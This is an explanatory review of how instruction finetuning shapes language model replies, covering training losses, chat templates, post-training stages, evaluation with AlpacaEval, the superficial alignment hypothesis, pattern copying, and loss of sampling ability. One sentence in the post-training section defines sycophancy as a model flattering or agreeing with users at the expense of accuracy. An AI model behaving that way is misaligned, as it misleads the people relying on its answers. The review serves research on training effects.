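# How instruction finetuning shapes a model's responses to inputs that resemble its training data

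## What instruction finetuning is and what counts as a similar input

Instruction finetuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into one that answers requests, and the model's later replies keep some features of the training pairs. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned a model only on school mathematics problems and then gave it general questions. It answered most of them in ordinary prose but ended with four hash marks and an integer, as the solutions in the mathematics set do.

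The strength of such a trace seems to depend on how closely the new input resembles the training examples. Testing this claim requires specifying what the training optimises, what text the model receives, and what "resembles" means.

### The training objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of the probable tokens becomes the next token, and the process repeats. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large body of general text, which is called pretraining. It continues a request plausibly, as it would any other text, so after a request for a tiramisu recipe it may well produce a request for a cake recipe rather than a recipe.

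Instruction finetuning, also called supervised finetuning or SFT, continues the training on $k$ pairs of instruction and response. Write $x_1$ to $x_k$ for the instructions and $y_1$ to $y_k$ for their responses. Hewitt and colleagues' objective is then to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)}{k}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response, given the instruction. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per response token. A token that the model already gives probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and a token that it gives probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the example differs from what the model would have written. The formula has no term for truth or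 helpfulness. The loss falls as the model's probabilities move towards the examples, including any habits the examples share.

Developers normally mask the instruction's tokens, along with any other text the model should read but not write, so that they add nothing to the loss. The masked text still conditions every response token. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses a dataset of 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion (60.8%) remain after masking. Because the loss adds up over tokens, long responses weigh more than short ones. Mathematics problems and the step-by-step records of coding agents make up 18.8% of the Rufus-Air examples but 49.1% of the tokens that count toward the loss.

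Masking the whole instruction may not be the best choice. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained five base models on three datasets under 35 different weightings of instruction and response tokens. The conventional weighting, which masks the instruction, never had the best average score in any of the fifteen combinations. This alone is weak evidence, because if all 35 weightings were equally good, any given one would still have about a two in three chance of never coming first. The gaps between the conventional weighting and the best one are stronger evidence. They range from under 1% to about 20%, although the best weighting was picked afterwards on the same benchmarks. The researchers suspect that full weight on the response makes a model memorise response patterns, but benchmark averages can't show whether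 it does.

### The chat template and the system prompt

A model receives one string of tokens, so the chat template converts each pair into a string. It wraps the system, user and assistant messages in fixed markers, usually special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text.

In one problem from the school mathematics set, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. In the format that Hewitt and colleagues use, the training string consists of a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that opens the user's turn, the problem, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the worked solution (48/2 = 24 clips in May, 48 + 24 = 72 altogether, `#### 72`), and an end-of-sequence token. At test time, the string stops after the assistant marker and the model generates the rest.

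The meaning of the markers matters little. Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the words "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B. But the special tokens themselves can have a drastic effect. While building a family of fully open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) added chat-formatted examples to midtraining, a late phase of base-model training on selected data. The resulting model emitted the special tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, the source of the school problems above, fell from 49.43 to 0, largely because the grading program could no longer parse the output. With the same template in plain text, the score was 46.02. The team removed the template from midtraining entirely and left the special tokens for the SFT stage.

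The system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation, usually by the developer, and often the user never sees it. In *Large language models for mental health*, a review for clinicians, Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues (2024) stress that an instruction is "simply part of the prompt". If $x$ is the user's message and $s$ the added instruction, the reply $y$ comes from the distribution $p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$. If $s$ is reworded as $s'$, the reply comes from $p_\theta(y \mid s', x)$. The parameters are unchanged, but the distribution differs, even if a human reader would take $s$ and $s'$ to mean the same. Two phrasings affect the reply similarly only to the extent that training has made them do so.

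The review gives the example of a patient who types that they want to stop taking antidepressants, with an added instruction to sound validating and reassuring. According to Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, the reply will mostly resemble the combinations of instruction and input in the finetuning data. They offer this as an explanation and report no experiment on it.

### The later stages of post-training

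Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, and instruction finetuning is usually its first stage. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) describes the two methods that commonly come next. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses triples of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, and each receives a reward. In one common variant, the model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response $i$ gets the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training then makes the above-average responses more likely. The reward may come from a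 program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Training recipes vary. Olmo 3 goes from SFT to DPO to RL. Rufus-Air has SFT, six stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and then RLHF. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and RL twice, and its second SFT round used the best outputs of the model from the first RL round. An SFT dataset can therefore contain patterns that a reward produced. It can also contain patterns from another company's models, since several of the public datasets behind Rufus-Air include responses written by DeepSeek-R1 and other models.

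This makes it hard to attribute a finished model's habit to one stage. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, could come from examples the model imitated or from responses it was rewarded for. The cleanest way to find the source is to compare checkpoints, the saved versions of a model after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus among its models because their developers released these checkpoints along with the training data. OLMo 3 also has a line that applies RL to the base model without SFT.

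### AlpacaEval win rates

Many experiments on instruction finetuning score replies with AlpacaEval, a fixed set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a strong language model acts as the judge and picks the better of two models' replies. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge picks the tested model's reply over the reference model's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers validated the judge against 20,000 human annotations.

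Judges of this kind favour long replies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by using a logistic regression to separate the effect of length from that of quality, then recomputing the win rate with the length difference set to zero, as summarised in *SP^2DPO* (2026). According to *RainbowPO*, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

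A win rate is meaningful only relative to its reference model. Hewitt and colleagues compare each model with an instruction-finetuned version of the same base model, so 50% means the two perform equally well. The base model Llama-2-7B, without finetuning, wins 2.4% of the time, and models that give reasonable replies generally win more than 10%. Chatterjee and colleagues use an older version of the test with a fixed OpenAI model as the reference and a different judge, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A win rate also doesn't measure how much a model copies its training data, since a good answer with four stray hash marks at the end can still win.

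### Ways an input can resemble the training data

An input can resemble the finetuning examples in phrasing, format or topic, or be close to them in an embedding space. Inputs that are similar in one of these ways often differ in another, so researchers need to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

Phrasing is the easiest to measure, by counting shared runs of words. To keep benchmark questions out of their SFT data, Chang and colleagues took about twenty eight-word phrases from each question, searched every training conversation for them, and dropped any conversation that contained at least half the phrases from a single question. Edit distance is a finer measure that counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. An instruction is called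 observed if its exact phrasing occurred in the finetuning data, and unobserved otherwise. Measures of wording can miss inputs that are closely related, though. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated multiple-choice question that is the same as a training example except for details such as the incorrect answer options. The two have an edit similarity of 0.699, well under the 0.9 that Google's Gemini team used as its threshold for a near copy.

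Format covers layout, markers and the type of answer expected. A simple program can check for it, for example by looking for lettered options, and an experimenter can vary it while keeping the content fixed, as the Olmo 3 team did with its special tokens. Format may matter more than identical content. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their midtraining data, yet the model trained on the leaked version did worse on GSM8K than the one trained on the cleaned version. They cite the developers of another open model, who suggest that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. This is plausible, but Ettinger and colleagues report no separate test of it.

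Researchers mostly identify an input's topic by the labels that come with the data. In the Olmo 3 SFT mix, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, 302,406 examples from a collection of real chatbot conversations are labeled "chat" and 149,958 synthetic problems from one source are labeled "math". Each label applies to a whole dataset, so a mathematics question in one of the chatbot conversations counts as chat.

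An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way. Barbero and colleagues' multiple-choice pair scores 0.986. Embedding search can also find pairs that word matching misses. An exhaustive eight-word search found 26 pairs of leaked mathematics and knowledge questions in the Rufus-Air data, and embedding search followed by a manual check then found another 42. But cosine similarity combines wording, format and topic in one number, so a high score could come from any of them. Barbero and colleagues remove special tokens, including the chat markers, before computing embeddings, so the markers don't affect their scores.

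Closeness in embedding space also doesn't prove that two texts pose the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for "semantic duplicates" of test items. A model that learns to solve a semantic duplicate can also solve the test item, however the two are worded. Among the candidates most similar to programming problems, the share of true duplicates ranged from near zero at the lowest similarities to 60 to 85% above a cosine of 0.8. Standard filters based on wording removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. When the researchers finetuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Finetuning on the nearest non-duplicates in the corpus barely changed accuracy, and they conclude that similarity of topic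 alone does not produce the gain. For MuSR, however, the highest cosine in the data they searched was only about 0.4, so even the nearest items were not very close, and the comparison is weak evidence about items that are close but pose a different problem.

### Finetuning data, pretraining data, and who can check

Each of these measures compares an input against a body of text, which can be either the finetuning data or the pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues point out that for a model finetuned only on poems, a recipe request is far from the finetuning data but not from the pretraining data, since the web is full of recipes. If the model writes a decent recipe in plain prose, its competence comes from pretraining, and the recipe may not be in verse because the request is so unlike the poems. A researcher who measured only "similarity to training data" could not separate these two effects,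 and might also attribute a poor answer to finetuning when the question was rare in pretraining.

Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the pretraining of Olmo 3 and 45 billion for its post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Spiesberger and colleagues could search all the post-training data they collected, but only a 1% sample of the pretraining mix. The two kinds of data are also no longer cleanly separated. The Olmo 3 team included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining because the base model scored better with them (50.7 against 48.8 on average), so a recent "base model" may already have been trained on many instruction pairs. To guard against this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an early OLMo model whose developers had not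 intentionally added instruction data to the pretraining data.

Such checks are possible because the Olmo, Apertus and Marin projects publish their data, which most developers do not. An open-weight release contains the finished parameters but often no data. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) is typical in listing the kinds of material in its SFT mixture but not the individual datasets. For closed models, outsiders usually do not have access to the parameters either.

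Testing the model itself may recover little of the missing information, although a model could be expected to give slightly higher probabilities to text it trained on. Under realistic conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model with SFT, DPO and RL on about 2.5 million examples, held out 250 examples per task at each stage, and tested whether twelve detection methods could tell these from examples used in training. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random held-out one. The best method averaged 0.529, where guessing gives 0.5. The best classifiers that used only the text, and not the model, reached 0.52 to 0.53. SFT examples were the easiest to detect, with a highest AUC of 0.618.

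Detecting one particular example in the finetuning data is harder than detecting that the data contained many similar examples, so these results do not rule out rougher inferences about what data a developer used. But they leave an outsider with no reliable way to measure how similar a given input is to a closed model's finetuning data.

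## What finetuning changes in the responses

To find out what a model learns from responses alone, Hewitt and colleagues left the instructions out of the finetuning data, a method they call response tuning. They replaced every instruction with an empty string and kept the chat template and the loss. The model was therefore trained to estimate $p_\theta(y)$, how probable a response is in general, instead of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, how probable it is given the instruction.

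The experiments used LIMA, a small set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen responses. A Llama-2-7B model trained on the responses alone won 43.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against the same model trained on requests and responses, averaged over five training runs. The base model won 2.4%. For OLMo-7B, the win rates were 43.7% and 4.7%. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the request, so the responses alone could have taught the model to match responses to requests. But after GPT-4 rewrote these 99 responses, OLMo's win rate was almost unchanged at 43.3%.

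### The response ranking test

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already links instructions to suitable responses, but gives some other text, such as a second question, a higher probability than any response. Training on responses makes all of them more probable, and the existing link then favours the right one. To test for the link, they drew random pairs $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions and responses, and checked whether

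$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time. The Llama-2-7B base model passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-finetuned model 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%, so finetuning did not improve the ranking in either model. But the test is lenient because the second response usually concerns a different subject, so a model can pass by ranking the on-topic response higher.

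These two seven-billion-parameter models date from 2023 and early 2024. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) found similar results with four slightly newer models of two to nine billion parameters. Human raters accepted 84% of replies from a response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% from a response-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

They also found that training on instructions helps the model meet the specific requirements of a request. On InFoBench, a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after instruction finetuning and 69% after response tuning. One request was for physics exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and used commas.

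An and colleagues then added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that prompted them. The response-tuned models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests and responses together. Each refusal included an explanation of which safety rule applied, so the responses carried some information about the missing requests.

### The three-rule adapter

If the base model already supplies the link, a very simple change to its output might be enough to make it answer. Hewitt and colleagues tried this without any training. They wrote a small set of rules by hand and multiplied the resulting distribution with that of the base model:

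$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $x$ is all the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rules give each token a score $r$, and $p_{\text{rules}}$ is proportional to $e^r$. A score of +1 therefore multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150.

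The first rule raises the score of the end-of-sequence token by 0.06 for every token of the reply, so after 100 tokens its weight is about 400 times higher. The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use in mistaken refusals, along with the angle brackets of the chat template, and slightly raises list markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark. The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the reply.

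None of these rules depends on what the instruction asks for. Llama-2-7B with the adapter won 24.4% of its comparisons with the instruction-finetuned model, about the same as the best model finetuned on a single task. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second to 16.3%, and removing the third to 14.3%. A simple change is therefore enough for basic instruction following, but finetuning may not make this particular change. The model with the adapter also lost about three-quarters of its comparisons, so it still lacks much of what finetuning provides.

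### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results fit a broader claim, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach the format. Zhou and colleagues finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with varied requests and a uniform response style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

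Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B-chat, which had both instruction finetuning and RLHF, with its base model token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and partial reply and recorded where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The two models differed most near the start of a reply.

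This is good evidence that the base model can continue an assistant's reply once it is under way. It is weaker evidence about whether the base model would have found that reply alone, because the chat model had written everything up to that point. Hewitt and colleagues add that even a small number of changes can be complex. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and the other 5% may be very hard to get right. Their adapter partly answers this concern, since its simple rules produced some instruction following. Another partial answer comes from Lin and colleagues, who left the base models unchanged and put a system prompt and three worked examples in a suitable style before each request. In their evaluation, the replies matched or beat those of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

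Most of this evidence comes from judges of open-ended replies, and such judges can reward style over substance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) finetuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the comparison prompt from *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA model's answers to these problems in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%.

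Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the mistakes of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all 7,500 GSM8K problems. Formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is fitted to the results. They found a similar trend on GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the mathematics results.

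Another experiment tested whether finetuning helps a model use facts it cannot have seen in pretraining. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's knowledge cutoff and put the relevant event in the prompt. Some questions required a second step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. The base model got 34 of these right, while a model first finetuned on older multi-step questions got 71. A base model finetuned only on the one-step questions, in the same format, got 51, so practice with the answer format may explain only part of the gain.

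These results rule out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a few examples bring out everything a model can do. They cannot show whether the later examples taught a new skill or made an existing one more reliable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes a measurable version of the hypothesis, based on the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a target score. The program may contain a prompt, finetuning data or changes to the weights.

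By this measure, a small amount of information can greatly improve a model's score. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. These checkpoints came from before midtraining, so they had not been trained on the instruction data that the Olmo 3 team added at that stage. Reaching the best score took much more information, about five million bits for Olmo 3 7B. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference, although that post-training had included GSM8K's training problems. All these lengths are upper bounds, because no method can compute the shortest program.

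The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model gains from changes to its final output layer. Such changes gave answers a step-by-step structure, often by starting them with words like "To find", but were not enough for good performance on GSM8K. The task complexity study argues in response that an ability can be easy to bring out without being accessible from the last layer alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a little finetuning on form alone taught a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the structure of an answer, and its reasoning improved during the RL that followed. Both sides provide good support for the weaker claim that models pick up style from far fewer examples than they need for accurate reasoning.

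### Pattern copying and factual errors

A style learned this quickly can do harm when the model lacks the knowledge to match. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) call it "pattern copying" when a model reproduces features of its training responses, and they distinguish two forms. In tone imitation, the model reuses tokens from the dataset, whether stylistic words or ordinary ones. In style imitation, it copies broader traits such as length, structure and amount of detail.

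How much a model copies depends on how the developer finetunes it. Full finetuning can change every weight. Low-rank finetuning, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Ghosh and colleagues used rank 8, so $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

A later study repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison on models trained with low-rank and full finetuning, mostly from the Llama-2 family. Low-rank finetuning mainly changed the first few tokens of each sentence and left the rest close to the base model. Using 326 times as much data made little difference to this pattern. Full finetuning, by contrast, changed tokens throughout the reply. About 81% of the words that began with a strongly shifted token also occurred in the finetuning data. This alone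 is weak evidence of copying, since common words would appear in any dataset of 52,000 responses.

Four experts marked phrases in the models' replies that were false or did not help to answer the request, then looked for the source of each phrase in the finetuning data. They linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully finetuned models to a training example about a related concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 from low-rank models. When asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one model drew on training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another model was asked what causes the northern lights and described good places to see them, as a training response had done.

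The 87% is a human judgement about which examples look related, although Ghosh and colleagues call this a causal analysis. An automatic search for near neighbours in an embedding space could easily miss these links, because the average semantic similarity between a test request and the example behind the error was only 0.418.

Changing the training data gives firmer evidence about style imitation. LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and a model finetuned on them often starts with correct facts and then adds made-up ones to fill out the answer. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to shorten the responses and finetuned the same base model on the shorter versions. The new model's answers contained fewer made-up facts and scored higher on factuality and helpfulness, but had less depth. On subjects where a model's knowledge was good, the original long style sometimes gave the better answer. The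 detail in the training responses therefore needs to match the base model's existing knowledge.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that a model finetuned with low-rank updates on 1,000 examples was more factual than one fully finetuned on 326,000. They conclude that instruction finetuning adds no useful knowledge, at least with the public datasets of the time. This is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' results, because Raghavendra and colleagues finetuned on examples of the task they tested, while Ghosh and colleagues used general-purpose datasets. Ghosh and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to specialised datasets, and they did not cover DPO or RLHF.

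However, low-rank finetuning does not always preserve a model's abilities. When An and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B using a higher-rank variant and ten passes through the Alpaca data, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 56.2 after training on full instruction-response pairs, and to 54.1 after training on responses alone.

### Loss of sampling ability

Finetuning also changes how a model spreads probability over several acceptable answers, which counting top-ranked tokens misses. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time.

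Jang and colleagues measure the error as the total variation distance between the target shares $p_i$ and the observed shares $q_i$:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B.

GPT-4o's base model is not public, so the comparison used open models of seven to eight billion parameters. Instruction tuning raised the average error over five target distributions from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B. Mistral's public description mentions supervised finetuning but not RLHF, which suggests that RLHF is not necessary for the effect. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and all of them failed on both uneven five-way targets. The finetuned Llama model did better than its base on one of the five targets, the 70/30 choice.

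For two other model families, Jang and colleagues could separate the effects of different kinds of training:

| Model | Training | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Base model | 0.236 |
| OLMo 2 | After SFT | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2 | After SFT and DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo 2 | After SFT, DPO and RL | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 | Base model | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 | Further training on non-instruction text | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 | Instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

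In OLMo 2, instruction finetuning accounts for about two fifths of the total increase and DPO for slightly more. Each stage builds on the one before, though, so these shares do not show what DPO or RL would do alone. In the Qwen2.5 comparison, Qwen2.5-Coder (middle row) was trained on trillions of additional tokens and sampled slightly better than the base model, so additional training in itself is unlikely to be the cause of the increase.

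Jang and colleagues also scaled the finetuning update directly. They multiplied the difference between OLMo 2's weights before and after SFT by a factor $\alpha$ and added the result to the base model. The error was 0.236 at $\alpha = 0$ (the base model), 0.317 at $\alpha = 1$ (the released model), and 0.410 at $\alpha = 1.25$. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights must have caused the increase in error.

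The training objective may explain part of the change. When a dataset gives one response per instruction, the loss keeps falling as the probability of that response approaches 1, even if other responses are equally good. Jang and colleagues make a similar point about rewarding answers individually, which favours repeating the best one. They did not test either explanation.

The effect also limits what we can conclude from token ranks. When Jang and colleagues scaled the Qwen2.5 update in the same way, the average probability of the model's top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. If the top answer stays the same, Lin and colleagues would count no shift, even though the model now rarely gives any other answer.

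The finetuned model still has the information about the distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in a single reply instead of one sample per call, the mean error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This matters to researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents. When GPT-4o answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys in the role of 100 different people, its answers had an error of 0.46 against the real results. Asking it directly for the distribution of answers reduced the error to 0.22.

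## Why learned patterns appear mainly on similar inputs

A varied dataset such as LIMA teaches a style that suits most requests, which makes it hard to tell how far the influence of the training examples reaches. Narrow datasets make this easier to see because their style is wrong for almost every other request. A model finetuned only on poems might answer everything in verse, or produce nonsense when asked for anything else. Hewitt and colleagues finetuned models on five narrow datasets, and for four of them, the models mostly neither applied the trained style to other requests nor responded with nonsense.

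### Finetuning on a single task

Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B were each trained on each dataset separately, with the same chat template and loss as ordinary instruction finetuning. The code examples come from MBPP, a set of short programming requests, and the mathematics examples come from GSM8K. As before, each finetuned model was compared head-to-head with the same base model finetuned on LIMA.

| Dataset | Examples | Input | Response | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
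|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Code | 374 | Short request | Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics | 1,000 | School word problem | Worked solution | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 571 | "Write a poem called X" | The poem | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for X" | Ingredients, then steps | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 1,000 | Two players' ratings | Moves of a game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

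All the models except the chess models won at least twice as often as their base models. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes do, and then gave a somewhat coherent answer. However, the replies were not reliable. For example, one model derived the name Kentucky from a "Col. James Kent".

The models always chose their most probable token, so the ordinary answers did not come from random sampling. But the researchers chose the length of training in a way that favoured models that answer general requests well. For each dataset, they tried between 5 and 20 passes through the data and kept the setting with the best win rate on 56 general instructions. A model trained for longer on poems might have written more poetry. The win rates therefore show that a model can learn a narrow task and still answer other requests, but they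 don't show how often this would happen if a developer optimised for the narrow task alone.

On inputs unlike the finetuning data, the models seemed to revert to what Hewitt and colleagues call "some general instruction following behavior". This behaviour differs from the base model's. Training on poems changed how the model responds to a request for a recipe, although it did not make the model answer in verse. A developer who has adapted a model to one task therefore can't assume that it will stick to that task when users ask for something else, and the researchers recommend testing it as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

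### Similarity of instructions and replies

To see when the narrow style does appear, Hewitt and colleagues gave a model finetuned on GSM8K the instructions from LIMA and plotted one point for each. The horizontal position is the cosine similarity between the instruction and the GSM8K instructions, computed from embeddings. The vertical position is

$$\text{sim}(\text{reply},\ \text{GSM8K responses}) - \text{sim}(\text{reply},\ \text{LIMA responses})$$

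A higher value means the reply looks more like a worked solution and less like a general answer. When the instruction was very similar to GSM8K, the reply followed GSM8K's style, including its unusual notation for calculations, which puts them in double angle brackets, as in `<<48/2=24>>`. At average similarity, the reply was ordinary prose except for the hash marks at the end.

The researchers describe this relationship in words and give no correlation or threshold. Part of it would probably appear without any finetuning on mathematics, because mathematics questions call for mathematical answers, which are closer to GSM8K solutions whichever model writes them. Plotting a LIMA-trained model's replies to the same instructions would have helped separate the effect of finetuning from the effect of the question's subject. The double-bracket notation is better evidence of finetuning's effect,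 since a model that had not trained on GSM8K solutions would be unlikely to use it.

### The answer marker and the chess games

Two results do not fit the rule that a pattern stays near its training inputs. One is the hash marks, which appear in most of the mathematics model's replies, including replies to instructions unrelated to mathematics. Every GSM8K solution ends this way, so the model's training data contained no replies that ended differently.

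The chess model's results are more surprising. Almost all its replies were chess games, including its reply to a question about the names of the states, which began 1. e4 e5. Yet its training inputs were pairs of ratings in square brackets, which look less like an English question than a school problem does. If the spread of a pattern depended only on how similar the inputs look, chess games should have been the pattern least likely to appear on other inputs.

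Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chess openings are partly responsible. Most games start with one of very few moves, so the first tokens are nearly the same in every training response. They did not test this, for instance by removing the opening moves. The recipe data suggest that a uniform opening isn't enough, because every recipe also starts with the same hyphen, yet only the hyphen appeared in the answer about the states, not the rest of the recipe format. Chess may differ because even a base model would most plausibly continue "1. e4" with more chess moves, whereas a hyphen can start a list on any subject.

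### How an update on one input changes another

Finetuning consists of many small updates, so one way to explain how a pattern spreads is to examine a single update. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study how a training step on an input $x_u$ with response $y_u$ changes the model's predictions on another input $x_o$.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the answer first for a model that gives a single output, such as the label of an image. The model computes a vector of scores $z(x)$, with one score for each possible output, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A training step changes the parameters by $-\eta$ times the gradient of the loss on $(x_u, y_u)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the change in the log-probabilities on $x_o$ is approximately their own gradient multiplied by this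 change in the parameters. Both gradients pass through the scores, and separating out that part gives a product of three terms:

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The product is easiest to read from right to left.

$G$ is the model's error on the training example. With the usual loss, it equals $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_u) - e_{y_u}$, where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 for the correct output and a 0 for every other output. If the model already predicts an example well, $G$ is small, so training on that example has little effect on the model's responses to other inputs.

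$K$ is the kernel, which determines how much of the correction reaches $x_o$. It multiplies the gradients of the scores on the two inputs:

$$K(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\, \nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$$

$K$ is large when the scores on both inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, so a step that corrects one prediction also changes the other. If the scores depend on different parameters, $K$ is close to zero and the prediction on $x_o$ barely changes.

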